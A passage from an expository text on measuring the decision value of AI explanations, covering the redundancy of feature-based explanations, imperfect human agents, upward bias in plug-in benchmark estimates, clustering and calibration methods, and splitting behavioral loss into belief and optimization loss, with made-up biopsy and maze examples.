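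## When an explanation tells an ideal agent nothing new

An ideal agent who has a patient's X-ray gains nothing from a heatmap laid over it. Guo and colleagues prove this for every explanation that a method computes from the features of a case and the model's prediction, which includes LIME and SHAP. With *X* for the features and *Z* for the explanation, as before, and *Ŷ* for the prediction, the proposition is

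*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*)

Such an explanation is redundant because the ideal agent could have computed it from the rest of the display, so its information gain is zero under any payoff. The agent could likewise have computed the prediction from the features, so both sides also equal *R*(*X*), the benchmark for an agent who has only the features.

### The proof and a worked example

Suppose the agent has seen the features *x* and the prediction *ŷ*. The explanation method can now produce only one output, *z*, and it produces that output whether the patient is ill or healthy. Since *z* is certain to appear in both states, seeing it gives the agent no reason to favor either one, and Bayes' rule leaves the posterior where it was:

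*p*(*s* | *x*, *ŷ*, *z*) = *p*(*s* | *x*, *ŷ*)

With the same posterior, the agent picks the same action and expects the same score. Averaging over all cases gives the proposition. Guo and colleagues use a more general argument, based on a 1953 theorem by David Blackwell on when one signal is at least as valuable as another in every decision problem.

To illustrate the result, suppose the AI in the made-up biopsy example flags the same 400 patients in 1,000 as before, but the physician can now also check the X-ray for two signs, an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs. The AI flags anyone who has either sign. The heatmap marks the heart if it is enlarged, and otherwise marks any fluid in the lungs.

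| Signs on the X-ray | Patients | With disease | AI | Heatmap marks | Probability of disease given the signs | Given the signs, AI and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart and fluid | 150 | 135 | Flag | Heart | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Enlarged heart only | 100 | 45 | Flag | Heart | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Fluid only | 150 | 60 | Flag | Lungs | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Neither | 600 | 60 | No flag | Nothing | 0.10 | 0.10 |

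The last two columns are identical because the signs determine both the flag and the heatmap. When skipping a biopsy has a payoff of 0.5, the ideal agent biopsies only patients with both signs and averages 0.56 per patient, with or without the heatmap.

The heatmap still carries information about the disease. Of the 250 patients whose heart it marks, 72% are ill, compared with 40% of those whose lungs it marks. An agent who saw only the AI's flag would earn 0.54, and adding the heatmap would raise this to 0.555. The heatmap's information gain is therefore 0.015 for an agent without the X-ray and zero for an agent with it.

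The model's stated confidence is also redundant if the model computes it from features the agent can see. Randomness in the explanation method adds no information either. LIME's random variations can produce slightly different heatmaps for the same X-ray, but the differences are unrelated to whether the patient is ill.

### Where the premises fail

The proof assumes that the explanation depends only on what the person sees. This assumption can fail for AI fact-checkers, which may consult documents that the user has not read. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 208 crowdworkers to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. The AI drew on two documents for each claim, and participants could open them with a click. An explanation that summarizes the documents can teach new facts to someone who hasn't opened them, but it is redundant for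 an ideal reader who has opened both.

The person must also see every feature the model used. In the loan example, the AI had bank records that participants couldn't see, so an explanation that mentioned frequent overdrafts would have given them new information. The result still holds if the person knows more than the model. An ideal physician who has also talked to the patient could still work out the heatmap from the X-ray.

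Finally, the ideal agent knows the information model, including how the AI behaves, and a newcomer does not. Suppose the newcomer can't yet read X-rays and is unsure whether the AI responds to the heart and lungs, in which case 60% of flagged patients are ill, or to a scanner mark at the edge of the film, in which case only the usual 30% are. If the newcomer considers these equally likely, and either kind of AI would flag 40% of patients, a flagged patient has a 0.45 chance of disease, which is just too low for a biopsy. A heatmap that marks the heart or lungs shows the newcomer what the ideal agent knew from the start, that the AI doesn't respond to the scanner mark, and raises the chance to 0.60. The newcomer can then act on flags for later patients even without a heatmap.

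Explanations can also teach people about the task itself. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) discusses a model for which the word "Chicago" is an important sign that a hotel review is fake. Crowdworkers wrote the fake reviews of Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay are less likely to mention a particular street or neighborhood. Few readers would guess that the city's name is suspicious, but someone who repeatedly sees it highlighted might work out why. The ideal agent already knows how often reviews with that word are fake.

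### Three agents who fall short of the ideal

If a redundant explanation improves people's decisions, they must have been using the rest of the display imperfectly. Guo and colleagues describe two imperfect agents that such an explanation can help and one that it can't.

The **misinformed agent** sees a blurred version of the features. For example, a hurried physician might see that an X-ray is abnormal but not which sign it shows. The physician's best policy is then to biopsy every patient with an abnormal X-ray, which earns 0.54. The AI's flag doesn't help, because it picks out the same 400 patients. With the heatmap, the physician can biopsy only the patients whose heart it marks, and earn 0.555. The heatmap's information gain is still zero, because the rational benchmark assumes an agent who sees both signs, so the whole improvement is a reduction in behavioral loss, from 0.02 to 0.005.

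More generally, an explanation can help this agent when it is easier to use than the features it comes from. Computer scientists have studied the same effect in information theory. The data processing inequality implies that processing data cannot add information, but it ignores how much computation is needed to use that information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) instead measures the information that an observer with limited computing power can use, and finds that computation can create it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned from the rules alone to play board games better than any human. In principle the rules determine the best move in every position, but no player can work it out from them directly.

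Mazes are a clear experimental test because anyone who can see a maze has all the information needed to solve it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked participants which of four exits was the true one. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its path highlighted on the maze, which crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. An ideal agent would find the exit unaided, so the highlighted path has no information gain.

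In an experiment with 340 participants, the path made no notable difference on mazes 10 or 25 squares wide. On mazes 50 squares wide, participants who saw it accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions and found the right exit more often. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. In further experiments, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the explanation took less effort to check and when a correct answer paid more. These results show that a redundant explanation can improve decisions. They are weaker evidence about heatmaps, because a heatmap for a wrong prediction seldom contains a mistake as plain as a path through a wall.

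The **misoptimizing agent** has the right probabilities but doesn't always choose the best action, perhaps for lack of time. An explanation can't improve this agent's beliefs, but it may help the agent decide when to rely on the AI. For tasks where the choice is to name the state, Guo and colleagues sketch a rule in which the agent follows the AI's prediction with a probability equal to the prediction's chance of being right, and otherwise makes its own choice.

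Suppose the agent alone picks the better action 75% of the time. When the prediction has an 80% chance of being right, the rule raises this to 95% (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75). When the prediction has only a 20% chance of being right, the rule lowers it to 60% (0.8 × 0.75), because the agent still sometimes follows advice that is probably wrong. The rule therefore helps the agent only if the AI is right often enough.

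The **uninformed agent** knows nothing about how the features or the predictions relate to the state. Guo and colleagues assume that people change their decisions only when their own understanding of the task gives them a reason to. This agent has no such understanding, so it cannot judge either the prediction or a heatmap. An explanation would help it only by giving information about the state directly, as stated confidence does.

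Chen and colleagues make a similar point with an alien who has to sort texts by topic but doesn't understand human language. If the word "basketball" is highlighted, the alien can learn that the model associates this string of symbols with sports, but not whether the model is right to do so. They prove that people who have seen a prediction need some knowledge of the task before an explanation derived from the model alone can help them judge whether the prediction is correct. The newcomer with the heatmap, for example, knew that a scanner mark has nothing to do with disease. A redundant explanation can therefore help only people who know more about the task than the alien but less than the ideal agent.

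### How informative is the ceiling?

The proposition is also why *R*(*X*) can serve as a ceiling for every explanation of this kind. As Hullman puts it, such an explanation can at most help people extract information that the model's inputs and outputs already contain. A benchmark based on the explanation alone would be too low because it would leave out the contextual part of the value.

But the ceiling may be so high that it is of little use for judging what people could achieve. In the maze task, an ideal agent is right every time. An agent who can't see the maze is right 25% of the time, assuming that the four exits are equally likely to be correct. The theoretic value is therefore 75 percentage points for both small and large mazes, although the highlighted path helped people only on the large ones.

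The human-complementary value distinguishes the mazes better. Vasconcelos and colleagues kept small mazes only if all six crowdworkers in a pretest had solved them, so there was almost nothing to add to people's own answers. They kept medium and large mazes only if at least one crowdworker had failed, so help could have improved some answers. But the path made no clear difference on the medium mazes.

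A low ceiling can thus rule a task out, but a high one is only weak evidence that an explanation will help. Some of the value that Guo and colleagues found in real chest X-rays may come from patterns that no physician could learn to see, even with a heatmap. A tighter estimate requires assumptions about how people use the explanation, which Guo and colleagues ask developers of new methods to state. In the made-up example, the theoretic value is 0.06, which is 0.56 minus the baseline of 0.50 from the prior alone. The heatmap is worth 0.015 to the hurried physician and nothing to one who reads both signs correctly.

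The ceiling can also be too low when people know nothing beyond *X*. Guo and colleagues warn that this can happen when researchers estimate the ceiling from groups of similar X-rays but generate the explanations from the original images. The explanations may then contain details lost in the grouping, so they are no longer redundant.

### Do people need to verify the advice?

Jessica Hullman suggests that the redundancy result may explain why some authors think explanations of this kind can't be useful. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), the best-known argument for that view, claims that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's recommendation. Here "helps" means that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. The claim covers single decisions, not other uses such as debugging a model.

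They compare a good explanation to the certificate for a hard computational problem. Coloring a large network with three colors so that no two connected points match can take an enormous search, but checking a proposed coloring is quick. Similarly, a person can check a highlighted path through a maze in moments, and needs to solve the maze only if the path is faulty. A faulty path doesn't prove that the exit is wrong, however.

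Heatmaps rarely allow such a check. They can mislead people by making a wrong answer look plausible, as when the AI highlights genuine praise in a film review that ends in disappointment, or by revealing bad reasoning behind a correct answer, which a person may then reject. Even someone who isn't misled still has to solve the problem from scratch. Fok and Weld care less about whether the explanation faithfully describes the model's reasoning, because an answer can be checkable even if the AI reached it some other way.

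For evidence, they classified 29 tasks from published experiments:

| Could people verify the advice from the explanation? | Tasks | Person and AI together beat either alone |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 |
| No | 24 | 3 |

In the three exceptions, people did just as well with only the prediction and the AI's confidence. The split is striking, but Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification after the results were public. The tasks also differ in other ways. The five successes are mazes and question-answering tasks, which have definite answers, while many of the others are forecasts, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which no explanation could let a person verify in advance.

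People don't always check advice even when they can. In an earlier question-answering study that Warren and colleagues cite, participants clicked on at least one of the AI's sources only 22% to 28% of the time. When Warren and colleagues put the documents a click away within the task, participants named them the most useful source of information. They used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed.

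In reply to Fok and Weld, Guo and colleagues argue that people can benefit from explanations that contain no direct information about the state. Whether they do depends on how well their understanding of the task fits the explanation and how their use of it falls short of the ideal. Guo and colleagues take verifiability to mean providing such direct information, but Fok and Weld mean something broader. Their leading example, the highlighted path, is redundant, so both groups accept that a redundant explanation can help by saving people effort.

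Fok and Weld differ from Guo and colleagues over tasks in which nobody can be sure of the answer. The heatmap raised the hurried physician's score from 0.54 to 0.555, while a policy of biopsying every patient the AI flags earns 0.54. The physician with the heatmap does better than either the physician or the AI alone, yet 28% of the patients whose heart it marks are healthy, so the heatmap verifies nothing. Taken strictly, Fok and Weld's claim rules out such an improvement without verification. But they also describe verification as a spectrum, and they could count a shift in probability as a partial check. Their claim would then be compatible with the example, and the two sides would disagree only about how often heatmaps help in practice. Fok and Weld expect such cases to be rare, whereas Guo and colleagues would compute the benchmarks and run the experiment for each task.

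## Estimating the ceiling from limited data

In the made-up biopsy examples, the probability of disease for each signal was known. With real cases a researcher has to estimate it, and the obvious method can give a perfect benchmark even when the signal is pure noise. Suppose a researcher labels 1,000 hotel reviews genuine or fake by tossing a coin for each one. The text then carries no information about the label, so nobody can expect to be right more than 50% of the time. But each text occurs only once in the data. If the researcher estimates the posterior for a text from the cases with that text, the estimate rests on a single label and is always 0 or 1. An agent who acts on these posteriors is right about every review, so the benchmark comes out at 100%.

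This is overfitting, because the agent's rule fits chance patterns in the sample that won't recur in new cases. Grouping the reviews and estimating one posterior per group reduces the error but doesn't remove it. In a group of ten, the agent picks the more common label. Even if the labels were coin tosses, the more common one would come up 6.2 times on average, rather than five.

| Reviews per group | Apparent benchmark |
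|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 10 | 62.3% |
| 100 | 54.0% |
| 1,000 | 51.3% |
| True value | 50% |

The excess over 50% is roughly 40 percentage points divided by the square root of the group size, so halving it takes groups four times as large. The last estimate in the table, 51.3%, puts all 1,000 reviews in one group, so it is also the researcher's estimate of the rational baseline from the prior alone. With groups of ten, the researcher would therefore estimate the value of information in the texts as 62.3 minus 51.3, or 11 points, even though the true value is zero.

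### Why the error is always upward

Statisticians call these figures plug-in estimates, because the researcher plugs observed frequencies into a formula meant for true probabilities. For each group, the agent chooses the action with the highest estimated score. Overestimating an action's score makes the agent more likely to choose it, so the chosen action's estimated score is too high on average. Collecting more groups of the same size doesn't help, because the estimates for those groups are also too high on average.

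*Certified Interface Aliases* (2026), a paper on AI models that process images and text, demonstrates this with a simulation in which the true gain from choosing the best action separately for each item was zero. The plug-in estimate of that gain was 0.125 with 80 items and 0.128 with 1,200. On real data, the plug-in estimate was 0.101. Choosing the actions with one set of measurements and scoring them with a second set reduced the estimate to 0.056, and none of eight decision rules fitted to the data achieved any of that remaining gain.

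Estimates of mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, are also biased upward. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) traces this bias to a difference in sample sizes, since all trials contribute to the overall distribution of responses but only a few to the distribution for each stimulus. The sample sizes for the baseline and the benchmark differ in the same way. For a suitable payoff, Amin and colleagues also express the value of a signal in terms of mutual information, so the two biases are closely related.

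Health economists face an easier version of this problem. *Multilevel and Quasi Monte Carlo Methods* also defines the value of learning an uncertain input to a cost model as a benchmark minus a baseline. Because the model is a computer simulation, an economist can generate many outcomes for each value of the input, whereas a researcher with hospital records has only one outcome per X-ray. Recruiting more participants adds judgments of each X-ray but no new outcomes.

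### An upper and a lower bound

In their 2024 framework for measuring reliance on AI, Guo and colleagues accept that the true benchmark can't be determined exactly and estimate upper and lower bounds for it. The upper bound is the overfitted figure, which treats the observed frequencies as the truth. If every case is unique, the ideal agent, who chooses between the person's answer and the AI's, errs only when both are wrong. In the loan example, where people were right 70% of the time and the AI 77.5%, that gives an upper bound of 93.25%. The true benchmark without the flag is 77.5% if nothing in the applicants' files helps the agent choose.

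For the lower bound, Guo and colleagues use k-means to group the signals into clusters of similar cases, and let the agent see only the cluster. An ideal agent with the full signal could always group the cases in the same way, so clustering can't raise the expected score. But this argument fails if the clusters are so small that their posteriors are overfitted too. Guo and colleagues therefore split the data at random, estimate the posteriors on one part and check the score on the other. They choose the number of clusters by weighing a higher score against a wider gap between the scores on the two parts.

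For the coin-flip reviews, the upper bound would be 100% and the lower bound about 50%, which is the true ceiling. The upper bound is a poor guide for free text because a researcher who uses it will count participants' failure to predict coin tosses as behavioral loss. The main results in the 2024 paper use the upper bound, but Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with clusters, which suggests that they don't depend on the overfitting.

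### Coarsening step by step

*Explanations are a Means to an End* replaces the two bounds with a single estimate from coarsened signals. The procedure of Guo and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Split the cases at random into a training set and a test set.
2. List the numbers of clusters to try. Most of their demonstrations use 10, 20 and so on up to 100.
3. Cluster the explanations. Divide each explanation cluster by the AI's prediction, then cluster the features separately within each of the resulting groups.
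4. Using only the training set, estimate the probability of each state in every feature cluster, and find the best action for it.
5. Score these actions on the training set, on the test set and on all cases together.
6. Discard the grouping if the training score exceeds the test score by 0.01 or more. Among the groupings that remain, keep the one with the highest score on all cases.

For example, with two possible predictions and ten explanation clusters, the third step produces 20 groups. If there are 100 feature clusters in total, each group has five. If no grouping passes the last step, the procedure returns no estimate.

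The nesting in the third step keeps the estimates consistent with the redundancy result. Someone who knows a case's feature cluster also knows its explanation cluster and its prediction, so the explanation can't be more informative than the features. If the researcher clustered X-rays and heatmaps separately, the heatmap clusters might preserve a detail that the X-ray clusters had lost. The heatmap would then appear to have an information gain, which is impossible with the original images. For the same reason, when a study has several explanations, Guo and colleagues run the procedure on all of them together.

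Capping the gap between training and test scores protects against overfitting. Suppose 10,000 reviews are labeled by coin flip, and half are used for training. If they are grouped into 100 clusters, each cluster would hold 50 training reviews. The training score would be about 55.6% and the test score about 50%, so the procedure would normally discard the grouping. Informative signals tend to overfit less, because if 90% of the patients in a cluster are ill, even a small sample will nearly always point to the right action.

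A cap of 0.01 is strict in principle, but the test score is uncertain. With 500 test cases and 80% accuracy, its standard error is 1.8 percentage points, which is more than the cap, so some overfitted groupings will pass by luck, especially in a search over many groupings. The paper is also slightly inconsistent about how to choose the grouping. The main text uses the best score on held-out cases, while the detailed algorithm ranks groupings on all cases, including those used for training. If the training and held-out sets are the same size, the cap keeps the resulting excess over the test score below 0.005. That excess is small compared with the value of about 0.12 that Guo and colleagues found for chest X-rays, but it matters for an explanation that changes accuracy by one percentage point. A third set of cases, left untouched until the grouping is final, would give an unbiased score for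 that grouping.

These errors make the estimate too high, while grouping makes it too low by discarding information. How much it discards depends on what the clustering method treats as similar. Two reviews may land in the same cluster because both describe breakfast in Chicago, even if the wording of one would reveal that it is fake.

### What participants should see

In the biopsy example with two signs on the X-ray, an ideal agent earns 0.56 per patient. If every patient with an enlarged heart is grouped into one cluster, with or without fluid in the lungs, the benchmark falls to 0.555. A physician who reads both signs on the original X-rays would score 0.56 and beat that benchmark. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend showing participants the coarsened signals. The AI and the explanation method should also work from these signals, so that their outputs stay redundant with them. For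 images, Guo and colleagues mention a composite made by overlaying all the images in a cluster.

A reanalysis can't meet this condition, because the participants have already seen the original material. Its estimates of the benchmark and the behavioral loss may both be too low by the value of whatever information the grouping discarded. The published data for one study of hotel reviews did not include the explanations participants saw, so Guo and colleagues generated new ones from the original instructions.

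The recommendation is also awkward for new experiments. A composite of forty chest X-rays is a blur, and there is no obvious composite of forty reviews. An explanation that helped people with composites might not help them with real cases. It seems better to choose tasks with a few simple features, for which the researcher can estimate the probabilities directly. Grouping cases by hand is a partial solution. For an experiment on deepfake videos, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, described each video by seven yes-or-no labels, such as whether it was blurry or showed a flickering face, which gives at most 128 distinct signals. But the participants watched the whole video, so they could have used clues the labels don't cover.

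### Training a predictor instead

Clustering treats all cases in a cluster alike. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities*, Guo and colleagues avoid this by training a statistical model to predict the state from the signals. The ideal agent uses the model's output as its posterior and chooses the best action under it. The benchmark is the agent's average score. To estimate the human-complementary value of a signal, the researcher trains one model on people's decisions and the signal, and another on the decisions alone.

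The model must predict well on cases outside its training data, which the researcher can check by cross-validation. It must also be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the cases it gives a probability of 0.7 should be positive. In the biopsy example with a single flag, a model might separate flagged from unflagged patients perfectly but give the flagged ones a probability of 0.45 instead of 0.60. The agent would then skip every biopsy, and the flag's value of 0.04 would disappear.

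Guo and colleagues prove that this kind of error is at most twice the range of the payoff multiplied by the expected calibration error, which is the average distance between the predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies. This limit applies only to what the agent could recover by replacing one action with another wherever it occurs, not to information that the model doesn't capture. For example, a model that gives every patient the prior probability of 0.30 is perfectly calibrated, yet an agent who relies on it gains nothing from the flag.

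The choice of model matters a good deal in their own test on chest X-rays. The payoff was the quadratic score:

| Model | Accuracy | Average quadratic score | Calibration error | Estimated value of the X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 77.5% | 0.834 | 0.039 | 0.086 |
| Gradient boosting (many small decision trees) | 77.1% | 0.841 | 0.026 | 0.108 |
| Neural network | 78.9% | 0.853 | 0.036 | 0.076 |

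The highest estimate is over 40% above the lowest. For the neural network, the theoretical limit on the error is 0.072, almost as large as the estimate itself. The best-calibrated model gave the highest estimate, which Guo and colleagues read as support for judging models by calibration, but the worst-calibrated model, linear regression, gave the second highest.

The table is also internally inconsistent. Subtracting each estimated value from the model's score should give the same baseline every time, but it gives 0.748, 0.733 and 0.777. The first two are too low for an ideal agent, who can earn 0.75 under the quadratic score by always reporting a probability of one half. The scores and estimated values therefore can't all refer to the same cases and baseline. The comparison shows that estimates can vary widely between models, but it is weak evidence about which model to trust.

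Clustering and prediction each produce a decision rule. Anyone with the same signals could follow that rule, so its expected score on new cases is a lower bound on the ceiling. A researcher can try several groupings and models and keep the best, as long as the final score comes from cases that were not used to build or choose the rule. This search cannot show how much information all the rules missed.

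### Do people know something the data leave out?

A ceiling based on the model's features is too low if people have other knowledge, as a physician does after talking to the patient. Guo and colleagues test for such private information by giving the ideal agent people's unaided decisions as well. Writing *X*ₘ for the features the model receives and *H* for those decisions, they check whether

*R*(*X*ₘ, *H*) > *R*(*X*ₘ)

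If the benchmark rises, people's decisions contain something useful that the features lack, and the higher benchmark becomes the ceiling.

Overfitting alone can produce a rise. With coin-flip labels and groups of 100 cases, the apparent benchmark is 54.0%. If participants also guess at random, their yes-or-no answers split each group into two of about 50, and the apparent benchmark rises to 55.6%. The researcher would mistake the 1.6-point increase for participants' private knowledge. Answers on a percentage scale would make the groups even smaller unless the researcher binned them first. The comparison is meaningful only with scores from held-out cases.

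Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test that needs no benchmark. They pair cases whose recorded features are identical or nearly identical, then swap the expert's two predictions in a random half of the pairs. If the expert used only the recorded features, the swapped predictions should fit the outcomes about as well as the real ones. They repeat the swapping many times and count how often the swapped predictions fit at least as well as the real ones.

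Suppose there are 40 pairs of patients with matching records. In each pair, one patient needed to stay in hospital, and the physician admitted just one. A physician with no private information would admit the right patient in about 20 pairs. Such a physician would have about a 1 in 900 chance of admitting the right patient in 30 or more.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency physicians deciding whether to admit patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard risk score with nine inputs was arguably more accurate than the physicians, but the test gave strong evidence that their decisions contained information the score lacked. Comparing average accuracy would have missed this, since a person can know something valuable and still make poor use of everything else. The extra information may not have been strictly private, because the test accounted only for the score's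 nine inputs and not for the whole medical record.

The swapping test requires close matches, which become harder to find as the number of features grows. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) extends the idea from pairs to larger groups of cases that an algorithm can't tell apart. If people's predictions correlate with the outcomes within such a group, people are adding information there. This also shows which kinds of cases are worth consulting people about.

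Neither test measures the payoff from private information, which may be zero if the information never changes the best action. The benchmark comparison does, but it misses knowledge that people's decisions don't reveal. For example, a physician might disregard a patient's remark until a heatmap draws attention to the heart and makes the remark seem relevant. The physician's unaided decisions would not reflect the remark, so the score with the explanation could exceed even the higher ceiling.

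### Intervals around a biased estimate

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues report their estimates with bootstrap intervals. They resample the data 1,000 times, drawing cases at random and allowing repeats, and recalculate the estimate each time. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results, and it shows how much the estimate depends on which cases happened to be in the sample.

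The bootstrap interval doesn't correct for overfitting. If every review is unique and its label is a coin flip, every resample gives a benchmark of 100%, so the interval has zero width. In the simulation from *Certified Interface Aliases*, the interval excluded zero in every run, although the true value was zero.

A bootstrap can also leave out error in the estimated posteriors, which may account for most of the uncertainty about the ceiling. As written, the 2024 procedure of Guo and colleagues estimates the information model once and reuses it for every new sample. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) similarly keeps the fitted models fixed when measuring how much a feature adds to the best achievable prediction, because errors in those models have only a second-order effect on the result. But it offers this procedure for features whose importance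 is not zero, and researchers often want to know whether a signal has any value at all. A simple check is to shuffle the labels among the cases and rerun the whole analysis, including the choice of clusters. Any value that remains is due to overfitting.

### When the payoff is uncertain

Even with a perfect information model, a researcher may not know the right payoff. Doctors, for instance, may regard a missed disease as worse in a young patient than in an old one. Guo and colleagues deal with this by computing the benchmark for a whole family of payoffs. For a problem with two states, each payoff in the family has a threshold μ, the probability at which the agent switches from one action to the other. For thresholds up to one half, an agent who believes the probability of disease is *p* expects to earn

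½ + ½ |*p* − μ| / (1 − μ)

This makes a V when plotted against *p*, with its lowest point at the threshold, where the agent is indifferent between the two actions. Thresholds above one half mirror those below it. The family is useful because the best score under any other payoff is a weighted combination of these V shapes, apart from terms that information cannot affect.

For the AI that flags 40% of patients, with a 0.60 chance of disease after a flag, 0.10 without one and a prior of 0.30, the value of information varies greatly with the threshold:

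| Threshold | Value of the flag |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.075 |
| 0.30 | 0.171 |
| 0.50 (accuracy) | 0.080 |
| 0.70 | 0 |

Guo and colleagues define a signal's robust value as its smallest value over all thresholds from 0 to 1. By this definition, almost every real signal would be worthless. The flag, for example, has no value at thresholds of 0.05 and 0.70. The calculation is more informative if the researcher first rules out implausible thresholds. If doctors agree that the threshold for a biopsy is between 0.20 and 0.50, the flag is worth at least 0.075.

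Comparing two signals doesn't require such a restriction. If one signal's benchmark is at least as high as the other's at every threshold, that signal is at least as valuable in every decision about the same state, whatever the payoff. Guo and colleagues used this result to compare five AI models that read chest X-rays, at thresholds 0.01 apart. One model added more to radiologists' judgments than the other four at every threshold, so a hospital could prefer it on these estimates without deciding how bad a missed diagnosis is.

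A researcher who has coarsened the signals needs to repeat that step for each threshold, because the procedure is designed to find the best grouping for one particular payoff. In the two-sign biopsy example, patients with only an enlarged heart have a 0.45 chance of disease, and those with only fluid in the lungs have a 0.40 chance. At a threshold of 0.50, neither group should have a biopsy, so merging them does not reduce the payoff. At 0.42, only the first group should have one, but a grouping chosen for the higher threshold may have merged them.

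## Calibrating participants' answers and sorting their losses

Two participants can fall equally far short of the benchmark for different reasons. One may be unable to tell risky cases from safe ones, while the other tells them apart but acts badly on the difference. To separate these problems, Wu and colleagues treat participants' answers as a signal in their own right. They imagine an ideal agent who sees only the answers, and not the original display, but knows how often each state occurs after each answer. That agent's expected score is the **calibrated score**. If *r* is a participant's answer,

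*C* = Σᵣ *p*(*r*) maxₐ Σₛ *p*(*s* | *r*) *u*(*a*, *s*)

This is the formula for the rational benchmark with *r* in place of *v*. In effect, the agent replaces each answer with the best action given what that answer predicts. The calibrated score can't be lower than the rational baseline from the prior alone, because the agent could ignore the answers. It can't be higher than the benchmark as long as participants know nothing about the case beyond what's in the display.

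With *B* for participants' actual average score, the calibrated score divides the behavioral loss in two:

*R*ᵥ − *B* = (*R*ᵥ − *C*) + (*C* − *B*)

The first bracket is the **belief loss**, which occurs when participants don't tell cases apart. The second is the **optimization loss**, which occurs when they don't act well on the distinctions they do make. Wu and colleagues report both as shares of the value of information.

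### Two people who never salt

Suppose the parking-lot experiment asks participants for the chance of freezing, and the researcher salts the lot whenever the answer is above 1/11, or about 9.1%. Ana reports 8% every day. Ben reports 4% for the two narrow forecasts, when the risk is low, and 8% for the two wide ones, when it is high. Neither ever reports a chance above 1/11, so the lot is never salted and both have an expected score of −7.96, the rational baseline.

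Ana's answers don't help the ideal agent. When she reports 8%, the chance of freezing is still the prior, 7.96%, so the agent still doesn't salt. Ben's answers are much more useful, because it freezes on 2.7% of the days when he reports 4% and on 13.2% of the days when he reports 8%. The agent can salt whenever Ben reports 8% and reach the full benchmark of −5.69.

| | Report, narrow forecasts | Report, wide forecasts | Score | Calibrated score | Belief loss | Optimization loss |
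|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8% | 8% | −7.96 | −7.96 | 2.27 | 0 |
| Ben | 4% | 8% | −7.96 | −5.69 | 0 | 2.27 |

Ana needs a clearer chart or practice reading it. Ben reads the chart well enough and only needs to learn that the days he rates at 8% are riskier than he thinks.

Optimization loss can also be larger than the value of information. The participant who salts only for the narrow forecasts scores −11.47, but the calibrated score is −5.69 because the participant's choices separate the risky days perfectly. The optimization loss is therefore 5.78 points, about two and a half times the value of information. Belief loss can never exceed the value of information, because at worst a person learns nothing from the forecast.

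The names of the two losses can mislead. Ben has no belief loss even though his stated beliefs are wrong, because the term refers only to whether his answers distinguish the cases. Wu and colleagues count faulty updating and ignorance of the prior as optimization loss. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) proposes a finer division into four losses: starting from the wrong prior, failing to extract information from the display, updating incorrectly, and choosing the wrong action. Ben's answers alone don't show whether he started with too low a prior or underestimated how much a wide forecast raises the risk. According to the paper, separating the four losses will usually take extra questions or benchmarks, and how to estimate them without bias is left open.

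### Poor estimates that contained good information

The fantasy sports experiment in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) shows what calibration can reveal in real data. The paper analyzed the answers of 622 participants, who each judged 32 charts of a team's predicted scores with and without a new player. For each chart, participants decided whether to pay 1 million in play money for the player, who would improve their chance of winning an award of 3.17 million. They also estimated how many times out of 100 the team would score more with the player than without. Paying was worthwhile if the true number was above 74.

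Participants underestimated the player's effect with every type of chart, and their average error ranged from 8.6 percentage points with quantile dotplots to 14.8 with intervals. Yet many people who estimated badly made good decisions. Kale and colleagues suggested that people may judge the same chart differently for different purposes.

Wu and colleagues compared participants' estimates and decisions on a single scale, the expected payoff per decision. They put the rational baseline at 1.57 million and the benchmark at 1.77 million, so the charts were worth 0.20 million. The stated payoffs imply 1.585 million for never hiring, which would make the charts worth slightly less. To score the estimates, they converted each one into a decision, hiring the player whenever the estimate was high enough. These decisions scored closer to the baseline than participants' real decisions did, and the real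 decisions scored fairly close to the benchmark. But when Wu and colleagues calibrated the estimates, the score rose considerably, and belief loss was fairly small.

Consistent underestimation can produce this pattern. Someone who reports 60 when the truth is 70, and 70 when the truth is 85, would never hire under the 74 rule, but their estimates, like Ben's, still separate the good players from the poor ones.

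Wu and colleagues conclude that participants got much of the information from the charts and made nearly the best decisions that information allowed, but had trouble expressing it as the requested number. They note that nobody was paid for accurate estimates. The requested number was also harder to judge from the charts than the team's chance of winning, which was what mattered for the payoff. Belief loss was lowest with quantile dotplots and highest with animated charts, perhaps because people stopped watching the animation too soon.

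This conclusion depends partly on a statistical model. Wu and colleagues calculated the scores from answers they simulated using regressions that Kale and colleagues had fitted to the data. The regression for the estimates assumes that the typical report is linear in the true probability on a log-odds scale. If real reports followed the true probability less regularly, the calibrated score could be too high.

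Wu and colleagues also calibrated the arrival times in the bus study. With every display except the single predicted time, participants' choices contained over 80% of the value of information in the brunch scenario, 65% in the festival scenario and 61% in the museum scenario. With the single predicted time, they contained only 47% in the festival scenario. Participants noticed most of the differences between forecasts, and much of their loss came from choosing the wrong minute in response.

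### How the answer format affects the split

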